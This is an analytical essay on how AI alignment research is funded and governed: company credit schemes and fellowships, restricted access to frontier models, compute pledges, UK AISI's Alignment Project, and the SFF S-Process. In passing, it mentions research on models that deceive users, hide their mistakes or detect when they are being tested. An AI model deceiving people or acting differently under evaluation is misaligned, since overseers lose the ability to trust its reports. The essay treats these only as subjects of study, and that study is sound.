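Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, before it went on sale, according to *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. The current scheme, described in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, is much more open. Anthropic staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and give successful applicants $1,000 in credits, occasionally more, to study safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It can reject any of them without explanation and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

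OpenAI also offers up to $1,000 in credits, reviews applications every three months and lists its areas of interest. One of them is interpretability, including how models work "mechanistically". But the credits pay only for publicly available models, and OpenAI's interface doesn't show their internal activity. Neither company names the people who choose or explains how they compare applications.

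OpenAI refers applicants to a separate policy on sharing and publication, while Anthropic's description of its programme includes no publication terms. Both hold researchers to their normal usage rules, which is awkward for anyone studying jailbreaks because their prompts look just like an attacker's. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if it suspends them by mistake. Anthropic can exempt someone who already works closely with one of its employees, but the employee has to start the approval process. Anthropic directs other jailbreak researchers to a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. A researcher's contacts can therefore affect which experiments are practical, even on a model sold to the public.

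The credits themselves give the companies little control over research, because most people can buy the same access, and $1,000 doesn't buy much of it. If each run of a long test costs $3, the credits pay for 333 runs, enough for a 96% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a model that does it 1% of the time and one that does it 2% of the time, researchers would need about 4,600 runs, which would cost about $14,000. A modest grant could cover that, so money is mostly enough for research on this scale.

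Thinking Machines Lab, which offers credits of up to $50,000 for work on open-weight models, says more about how it chooses proposals. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria: relevance to model safety, feasibility, whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to, and how simple and general the method is. A proposal could do well on all four without following any of the research directions the company suggested. The company promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline and to support the winners for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins.

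### Fellowships and the mentor's list of problems

Companies have much more influence when they pay the researcher. In November 2026 Anthropic invited professors, founders and senior engineers to apply for placements of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Each resident gets a mentor, frontier models and a computing budget, and works on a problem "outlined by Anthropic researchers" that suits their interests and background. The mentors' list of problems works much like a funder's call for proposals, but there may be no way to propose a problem that isn't on it.

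Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month post for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others that includes access to the company's internal tools for evaluating models. It too comes with a "scoped project" and mentors from the company. OpenAI's fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, provides credits, a stipend and mentoring but no access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI chose fellows for research ability, technical judgment and execution. The priority areas OpenAI (2026) announced include robustness, safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents.

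These places are scarce. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal site that tracks such schemes, cites an estimate that Anthropic's older fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or roughly 30 people. Granted AI, a grants directory, reports that each fellow gets about $60,000 of computing power, that over 80% of the first group published research, and that more than 40% then joined Anthropic full-time.

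The publication rate suggests that the company isn't using fellowships to keep findings secret. The hiring rate is harder to interpret. Fellows probably learn quickly from good mentors and want to stay, which benefits them and perhaps the field. But a company that chooses the problems and hires many of the newcomers it trains on them will also shape what the next group of mentors thinks is worth studying.

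Company research leads bring a new source of money but not always new opinions. Two of the four advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, one of the residency's possible mentors, used to work at MIRI, so the mentors don't all come from the same side of the debate over MIRI.

The training programme MATS runs a residency that takes up to 30 people a year to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months, with no fixed limit on computing power. Its advisers include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the companies still have some influence, but a resident can presumably ignore advice more easily than a fellow can ignore an assigned project.

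Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also paid for research through a shared fund, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropists supported it too. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, then took over. Manifund reports that the fund announced no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

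### Why companies keep their strongest models back

By late 2026, alignment researchers outside the AI companies often could not use the models they would most like to study. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

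Governments have restricted access too. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that they could carry out cyberattacks.

Companies have strong reasons to be cautious about access. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a public interface, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and whoever has the copy can train away the safeguards. Researchers who ask for a version without safeguards want the same thing an attacker would. Screening also takes staff time. Anthropic says it keeps nonpublic models out of its credits programme partly so that it can keep running such a large programme for free, and reserves them for a very small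 number of testing partners.

Secrecy also protects trade secrets and spares a company embarrassment, so an outsider can't tell from a refusal which reason mattered. One partial test is whether the company offers a safer alternative, such as running a researcher's code on its own computers and returning only the results. A company worried only about theft should be more willing to do that than to hand over the weights.

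Models kept internal still need to be studied. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal wouldn't make it safe. The company's staff may be using the model to write code and do research, and if outsiders can't examine it, everyone checking its behaviour works for the company that built it.

### New offers of computing power

On 13 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power it valued at $250 million to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. It will provide $50 million worth a year for five years. According to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), most of this is for the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and University College London.

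At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, $50 million would keep about 2,300 chips running all year, which is a lot of computing power for academic safety research. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful computer, has 5,400 chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, so the money would cover a little over two-fifths of that number.

It's not yet clear who will decide how to use the computing power Nvidia has pledged. Researchers will get it through British cloud companies, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that the companies' names and terms were still unsettled. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that Imperial had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit. If universities and an open panel allocate the time, the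 pledge could support agendas that the main funders overlook. If Nvidia picks the projects, a company that sells the chips AI companies depend on will also help decide which research gets support.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September. The fund will pay for researchers' time, access to models, and help from experts on Mercor's platform. Mercor lists interpretability, control and models that can tell when someone is testing them among the fund's topics. Only institutions in the US or UK can receive awards, which excludes independent researchers. Start-ups that sell AI training data can't apply either, which excludes some of Mercor's competitors.

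Neither offer gives anyone access to a closed model's internals. They help most with open-weight models, which are free to download but can be expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that costs about $24,000 a month. MATS gives each participant $2,000 a week for computing, or $24,000 over its 12-week programme. The full allowance would therefore keep such a model running for about a month, and training it further would cost more.

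Shared facilities reduce this cost. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, paid for Isambard-AI, according to NVIDIA's *The AI Makers*. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets academics inspect and alter the internals of large open-weight models over the internet, without each running a copy. Some funders also lend equipment. Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call could ask to use its processors (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*).

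### What open-weight models can and can't show

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. A delay of that size hardly matters for most research on how language models work.

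Researchers can use open-weight models to develop probes, test whether a method for altering a model's internal activity has side effects, or train a model to deceive and see whether someone else can catch it. They can also publish everything others need to repeat the work. Even fellows at AI companies often choose these models. *Persona Vectors* (2025), an interpretability project that Anthropic cites as an achievement of its fellowship, ran its experiments on two small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta.

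Open-weight models are less useful for questions about a particular closed model. A probe that works on Kimi may fail on Claude, and the only way to find out is to run it on Claude. Outsiders also can't use open-weight models to check a company's private safeguards, learn whether a specific training run taught a model to hide its mistakes, or see how staff supervise a model they use internally. The three-month estimate compares only public models, so if Axios is right, the gap between open-weight models and the strongest internal ones must be larger. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models more capable than any that can be downloaded.

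Theorists face a different obstacle, because most developers of open-weight models release the final weights without the training data or intermediate versions. A theorist can therefore see what training produced but not how. Some projects are fully open, such as Pythia, which was released in 2023 with its training data and 154 saved versions of each model. But its largest model had only 12 billion parameters, so a theory tested on Pythia might not hold for systems many times larger.

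Researchers who study open models in place of closed ones also share an assumption, that the two resemble each other in the ways that matter for safety. If fifty groups develop their methods on the same two or three open-weight models, the methods may all depend on some quirk of those models and fail on others. Funders could reduce this risk cheaply by asking grantees to test their methods on models from several developers, including one released after the method was finished. If a method kept working on each new model, that would be decent evidence that it might work on a closed one.

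### Letting someone other than the company decide

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside testers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies could also let universities or other independent bodies approve testers in advance. This would help researchers who have no contact at Anthropic who could get them an exemption.

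Attackers could claim this protection by calling themselves researchers, and the harm they could do grows as models improve. Approving researchers in advance solves part of the problem, but a company might still want to block a dangerous request from an approved account. The protection would also make research safer only for those studying public models. It wouldn't give researchers more access to model internals or unreleased models.

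Independent panels could go further. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues suggested a review board that would consider researchers' proposals and decide who should get access to what. Facebook had tried something similar in 2018, when it agreed to let Social Science One, an academic body, choose which researchers could study its data. But Facebook still controlled the data, and in 2021 it admitted that some of what it had supplied left out about half of its US users. An AI panel would therefore need a way to confirm that researchers were testing the model the company actually used.

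A legal duty could supply that, because a regulator can punish a company for giving false information. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms, and national regulators decide which researchers qualify. The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) generally commits companies that sign it to giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. But the companies set the criteria for choosing among applicants, and the commitment doesn't cover models that never go on the market. Amodei has proposed US legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies.

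Such duties give more people access to a model, which creates more ways for it to leak. This is a serious drawback if the model is too dangerous to sell. The duties are also meant mainly for measuring the risks of a finished product. An evaluator inside a company might find that a model deceives its users, but someone with a new theory of why models become deceptive would still need the company's permission to test the theory.

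A panel could consider that kind of project if its remit included basic research. Its members would have to understand both the science and the security risks, and few people do. If it recruited people who already advise the main funders, an applicant they had misjudged would miss out on both the grant and access to the model.

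## Judging whether government and other outside funders decide independently

A government can pay for alignment research with money that owes nothing to Moskovitz, Tallinn or an AI company. It may still add no new opinion, because a ministry with few specialists of its own is likely to consult the people who already advise private funders. Four checks help to tell the two apart:

1. **Whose money is it?** Trace each backer's contribution to its source and note any conditions on it.
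2. **Who wrote the priorities?** Find out who drew up the list of topics, and whether it includes any that the main funders leave out.
3. **Who scored the proposals?** At each stage, work out who could reject an application and how many they rejected.
4. **Who already had money from the others?** Look up the winners in other funders' records.

The third check is usually the best evidence of independent judgment, because officials can choose projects themselves even when others supply the money and set the topics. The fourth is easy to misread, because two funders may back the same researcher just because she is good. It is better evidence of separate judgment when a funder backs someone the other funders had rejected or never met.

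### Sixteen backers and £27 million

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new contributions of £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that.

UK AISI lists sixteen backers. Six are public or research bodies: UK AISI itself, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The other six are Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

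The sixteen names represent fewer than sixteen sources of money. The Canadian institute contributes through CIFAR, Renaissance helps administer OpenAI's grant, and one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sponsors all three British bodies. If Renaissance put in no money of its own, there are twelve sources.

Most of the project's twelve funders haven't published their shares. OpenAI's share is 21%. The project would have 1.5 effective funders if all the remaining money came from one source, and 10 if the other eleven gave equal amounts. Some of the money also has conditions. CIFAR said Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research.

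Coefficient Giving isn't on the list of funders, so the project does better than most on the first check. But the list does include Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Manifund counts among the field's regular funders, and two of the companies on it build the models that grantees will study.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". The dates support this, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant. The company said the money would fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the project's average of £450,000 per grant, £5.6 million pays for about 12 more. OpenAI also gave a good reason for wanting outsiders to choose, which was that "uncorrelated work" would matter most if today's dominant methods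 failed to scale.

OpenAI's statement is about its money, though. The company is also linked to the project through Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board and the project's advisory board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted when the fund opened.

### A different list of topics from familiar people

UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately picked research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It arranged them as questions for particular disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, by contrast, every starred area involved language models or other trained networks, and a cryptographer would have faced a high bar.

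The list still draws on the same community. UK AISI explained that some areas had more detail because its own alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions were therefore about debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, had proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the four advisers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. UK AISI also referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas.

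An advisory board of seven might have pulled the priorities in another direction. Its members are:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department
- Marcelo Mattar, a cognitive scientist at New York University
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
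- Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research

Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised the project for seeking provable guarantees, an interest that few of the main private funders share. Shlegeris's organisation, however, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving.

How much power the board has is unclear. UK AISI says that its members "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. At the launch, the UK government also described the project as guided by the board, but in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it described the project as led by the board. The published selection process gives the board no vote on individual grants.

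### Who turned down 740 applications

The project received 800 or more applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, so about 94% of the rejections happened before the shortlist.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the research sponsors, who are specialists at the institute, reviewed the expressions of interest. The independent panel that assessed full applications could therefore choose only among the 101 proposals that the sponsors had let through. A selection board then made the final decisions.

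The first stage was also quick, with results due a week after the 10 September deadline. Each form allowed up to 1,200 words on the problem, deliverables and budget, so 800 applications could contain nearly a million words. Applications opened in July, so staff may have started reading before the deadline, but many academics will have applied at the last minute.

Sponsors judged each form by five criteria, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out:

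| Criterion | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims, preferably in a priority area |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, with a realistic timeline and budget |
| Innovation | Originality beyond incremental improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use |
| Capacity | A team with the expertise and track record to deliver |

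None of these criteria requires a belief about when powerful AI will arrive. UK AISI also said it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits. Actionability is probably the hardest criterion for theorists to meet, because sponsors were to consider how the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators.

Applicants had to pass all five criteria. If a sponsor has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good proposal on each criterion, and these errors are independent, the proposal has a 59% chance of passing them all. Unusual proposals would do worse if, say, their feasibility is harder to judge. UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so they can't tell which criterion they failed.

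Sponsors helped shortlisted applicants with their theory of change (their account of how the research would make AI safer), plan and budget. UK AISI sensibly kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", but sponsors still influence the applications the panel reads. An economist who has never written about alignment gains a lot from this help, and may also adopt the institute's view of the problem. UK AISI could measure the effect by asking outside readers to compare a sample of first drafts with the final versions.

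Backers can score applications themselves, which could add further opinions. But UK AISI hasn't said which backers did so, or whether any project won money because a backer disagreed with the panel.

### A grant to an adviser's organisation

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for Scientist AI, a system it is building in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with goals.

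In its one-sentence published rule on conflicts of interest, UK AISI promises to consider them from the first stage onwards, but it doesn't explain how it handles an application from an advisory board member's organisation. Its guidance doesn't name the panel or the selection board, so outsiders can't check whether Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. He may well have had no part in it, and LawZero might have won under any rules. UK AISI could settle such questions with little effort by publishing a short note with each award listing who had stepped aside.

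LawZero is also the clearest case of overlap with other funders. It named Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute among its first donors, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation backs it too. Schmidt Sciences has therefore supported LawZero both directly and as a backer of the Alignment Project.

Research agendas can differ even when their funders overlap. In Dung and Mai's comparison, Scientist AI was the only technique that didn't share a weakness common to the other six. Another grant to LawZero adds little evidence that funders decide independently, but it may still make the field's bets more varied.

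### Economists, physicists and people already in the field

Five other projects give some idea of how many winners were new to alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is how an AI system's behaviour would change if its designers could decide what it remembers and forgets.

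Two projects come from Stanford researchers in statistics, engineering and management science. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads the second project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

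In a third Stanford project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Silverstein is a physicist new to the field, while Ganguli was already known in it and had won an interpretability grant in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals.

The fifth project went to three researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen whose groups already work on AI safety. They will study how models detect that someone is testing them, and the grant pays for five people to work on this full-time for two years. Some grantees also have money from Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, lists both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving in its acknowledgements.

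Of these six projects, including LawZero, three are led by people from neighbouring disciplines, two by people already working on AI safety, and one by a mixture of the two. The sample isn't random, because UK AISI chose three of the six to illustrate the project's range and universities publicised the others. Checking all 60 names on the published list against other funders' records would give a proper figure.

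The rules probably kept some newcomers out. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which excluded most doctoral students, although UK AISI offered to match independent researchers with a host. It also warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Applicants came from 42 countries and winners from 8, though many of the 42 may have accounted for only one or two proposals each.

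### No second round in 2026

In February UK AISI said a second round would open in the summer. By August it had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* saying that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI expected most Alignment Project work to last between 6 and 24 months, with one year as the default. Many grantees will soon need a new funder, and Coefficient Giving is the largest they could approach. If they do, its staff will decide which of the Alignment Project's bets continue to get funding. Five-year grants to fewer people might have better protected the institute's independent judgment, but would have backed fewer new ideas.

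### The institute's earlier grants

UK AISI's first grant scheme relied much more on outsiders. Two bodies within UK Research and Innovation, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The scheme offered up to £200,000 per project for systemic safety, meaning the resilience of hospitals, markets, workplaces and other parts of society that use AI.

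More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the 82, and UK AISI picked 20.

| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27%) | 101 (about 13%) |
| Funded | 20 (about 7%) | 60 (about 7%) |
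| Who made the shortlist | Over 150 external reviewers | The institute's research sponsors |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Outside expert panel | Panel independent of the sponsors |
| Who made the final choice | The institute | Selection board |

The success rates were almost the same, but in the earlier scheme outsiders made at least three-quarters of the rejections. If each application had three reviews, the average reviewer read about six applications, or 2% of the total, so one reviewer's dislike of a method would have had little effect on the portfolio.

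The 20 projects look varied, even though the institute made the final choice and could have picked ones that suited its own tastes. They include a study of how automation affects operators' skills, a system for monitoring AI in hospitals, and work by Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang on how AI should handle choices in which neither option is better.

UK AISI has since moved the early decisions in-house. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, used research sponsors much as the Alignment Project did, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Specialists are probably better than a mixed group of 150 academics at spotting a flawed alignment proposal, but they are also more likely to know the applicants and to have learned the subject from the same people as other alignment funders.

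### Research agencies in the United States and Britain

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) worked with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to start a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The programme funded research on systems that learn from data, so it rested on Open Philanthropy's main technical assumption. A theorist whose work didn't involve machine learning would have had no reason to apply.

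NSF's scoring of proposals was more independent than the source of the money or the choice of topic. NSF normally asks outside academics to judge proposals on their intellectual merit and wider benefits, and its program officers then recommend awards. Few of those academics owe their careers to AI safety philanthropy. But NSF and Open Philanthropy probably drew on similar applicants, since almost all the named winners of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call were academics.

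AI Forge, a 2026 programme, brings together NSF and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. NSF usually relies on panels to choose projects, while a DARPA programme manager usually has wide freedom to set a goal and pick the teams. AI Forge will therefore add many academic opinions if NSF panels select the projects, but only one opinion, quite possibly an unusual one, if a single manager does. A military agency may also care more about whether a system works reliably under attack than about whether a future system will seek power.

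ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, also gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. Its Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and formal verification. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list did not include formal verification, so ARIA made a large bet that the main private funder had not made.

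Safeguarded AI's £59 million follows one director's vision, so it represents a single judgment. Some familiar names also recur, including Bengio, who became the programme's scientific director in 2024. ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, also backs the Alignment Project, so counting the two programmes as wholly separate would overstate the number of independent judgments among British funders.

### What funders lose by pooling

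Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and other funders have issued a joint call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Open Philanthropy had no separate area for this topic in 2025, so the call is a useful addition. But a researcher with an unusual idea gets only one chance with these funders, when separate calls would have offered several.

Suppose four funders judge proposals independently. They could run four calls, in which any one of them can fund a project, or one pooled call, in which three of the four must agree:

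| Chance that each funder likes the proposal | Four separate calls: at least one funds it | One pooled call |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99% | 82% |
| 40% | 87% | 18% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.4% |

Pooling greatly reduces the chance of funding for a proposal that divides opinion, but hardly changes it for one that nearly everyone likes. The bottom row shows an advantage of pooling, because if the 10% proposal is harmful, it would get funded a third of the time under four separate calls. Pooling also saves applicants a good deal of work, since they write only one proposal.

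Some partners would not otherwise have run their own calls, although the comparison assumes that all of them would. A foreign ministry with £1 million and no alignment specialists might have funded nothing, in which case pooling adds money without removing an independent judgment. Pooling removes more independent judgment when the partner, like Schmidt Sciences, has its own advisory board and calls.

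Funders that run a pooled call can keep most of the benefit of separate calls if they share one application form but score applications separately, and if each can fund a favourite that the others rejected. The Alignment Project's rules allow separate scoring. If partners in a pooled call published how often they disagreed, readers could see whether they were using that freedom.

### Funding other questions

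Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $500 million over five years. Its interests are democracy, education, work and the economy, culture, and security. These foundations had their own staff and grantees long before AI safety became a cause, and they start from a different question: who gains and who loses from AI that people already use.

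Adding $100 million a year from Humanity AI to Manifund's 2026 table would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 3.3. But a theorist whom Coefficient Giving had rejected would be no better off, because Humanity AI isn't looking to fund alignment theory. It disagrees with the main funders about which problems deserve money, which could matter a great deal if those funders have misjudged where the danger lies.

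On the evidence of the four checks, the programmes add very different amounts of independent judgment about alignment:

| Programme | Independent judgment added |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project | A moderate amount, mostly through its choice of disciplines, and so far for one round only |
| Systemic safety grants | A lot about AI's effects on society, but little about alignment |
| NSF with Open Philanthropy | A moderate amount in the scoring, and little in the choice of topic |
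| AI Forge | Possibly a lot, depending on who selects the projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | One strong and distinctive opinion, on formal methods |
| Joint call on interacting agents | About one opinion, unless the partners score and fund separately |
| Humanity AI | Almost none about alignment proposals, but a lot about which AI problems matter |

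## Spreading decisions across several deciders

A funder that consults several people can average their opinions or give each of them part of the budget to spend. The two methods can produce very different portfolios, even when the people and their opinions are the same.

Suppose two recommenders score three projects out of 10, and there is money for two of them:

| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
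|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the funder averages the scores, B comes first, and A and C tie for second. If the recommenders take turns choosing, they pick A and C, and B gets nothing even though it is the only project they both like.

Which method is better depends on why the recommenders disagree. Suppose a score of 10 means certain success and a 6 means a 60% chance. If one recommender is right about everything and the funder can't tell which, funding A and C guarantees exactly one success. Funding A and B would produce 1.1 successes on average, but with a 20% chance of none. If instead the disagreement is just noise, and the average scores give the true, independent chances of success, A and B have an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for A and C. In that case averaging gives both more successes on average and a better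 chance of at least one.

Noise is a serious worry because grant reviewers agree so little. The intraclass correlation at the Austrian Science Fund was 0.26, so if one reviewer scored a proposal 4 points above average, the next would score it only about 1 point above. If six reviewers' average was 4 points above, the next reviewer's score would probably be about 2.7 above. But this calculation treats anything that only one reviewer knows as error, so separate budgets make more sense for people who investigate projects closely than for people who spend ten minutes on a form.

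### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses separate budgets, but its funders decide how large they are. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone. It works like this:

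1. For each application, a recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.
2. Recommenders write notes, meet to discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funders read the notes, watch recordings of the discussions and draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves.
4. The algorithm hands out money in small steps, such as $1,000. At each step, a funder gives to the recommender with the highest remaining value, who gives to the project with the highest remaining value. The algorithm then updates all the values and repeats.
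5. The funders can adjust the final amounts.

The three projects show what this does. Suppose each recommender's score is the value of the first dollar, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The funder has $200,000 and trusts both recommenders equally:

| Who directs the money | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recommender directs half | $91,000 | $18,000 | $91,000 |
| The average of their curves directs it all | $59,000 | $82,000 | $59,000 |

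B now gets something even with separate budgets, because each recommender's favourite becomes less valuable as it fills up.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also uses the second method for part of its money. Its "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is a simulated recommender whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' curves. SFF's figures show that in 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, but none of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This fits the idea that averaging favours projects with broad support, but doesn't prove it, because the Freedom track may have met MIRI's needs before the simulated recommender's turn.

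### The 2026 main round

SFF's 2026 main round had twelve recommenders in three tracks and recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than double the top of its own estimate. The amounts come from Manifund, and the estimates for the tracks partly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $31.22m |
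| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | – | $10.40m |

The three Freedom recommenders directed almost half the money. Even if everyone within a track had equal influence, the money was about as concentrated as if eight recommenders had each directed an equal share. The funders chose this concentration, since the S-Process let them set the weights after seeing the recommendations and did not commit them to act on the opinions of all twelve recommenders.

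The round also had problems. Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that administers it. In September, he acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. SFC said it didn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. In October, SFF withdrew another recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

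SFC also consulted the panel of nine outside organisations described earlier. It has named four of them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF's 2025 recommendations included grants of $289,000 to $919,000 for each of these except the Center for Human-Compatible AI. These organisations know the field well, but they may compete for money with the projects they assess.

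*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes other problems. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, which would allow nine minutes for each of about 200 applications. One task was to skim 150 to 200 of them in an hour. The recommender read none in full, and thought some colleagues' curves misrepresented those colleagues' views, especially on pledges to match other donors' gifts. Decisions took five months. Even so, the recommender guessed that the grants would achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

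SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the detailed work. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process favourably. The number of applications had risen from about 120 in 2025 without a matching increase in recommenders' time, so growth caused at least some of the trouble.

### Speculators control who gets in

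SFF's roughly 40 Speculators are another set of deciders, since applicants need a quick grant from one of them to be guaranteed a place in the main round. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

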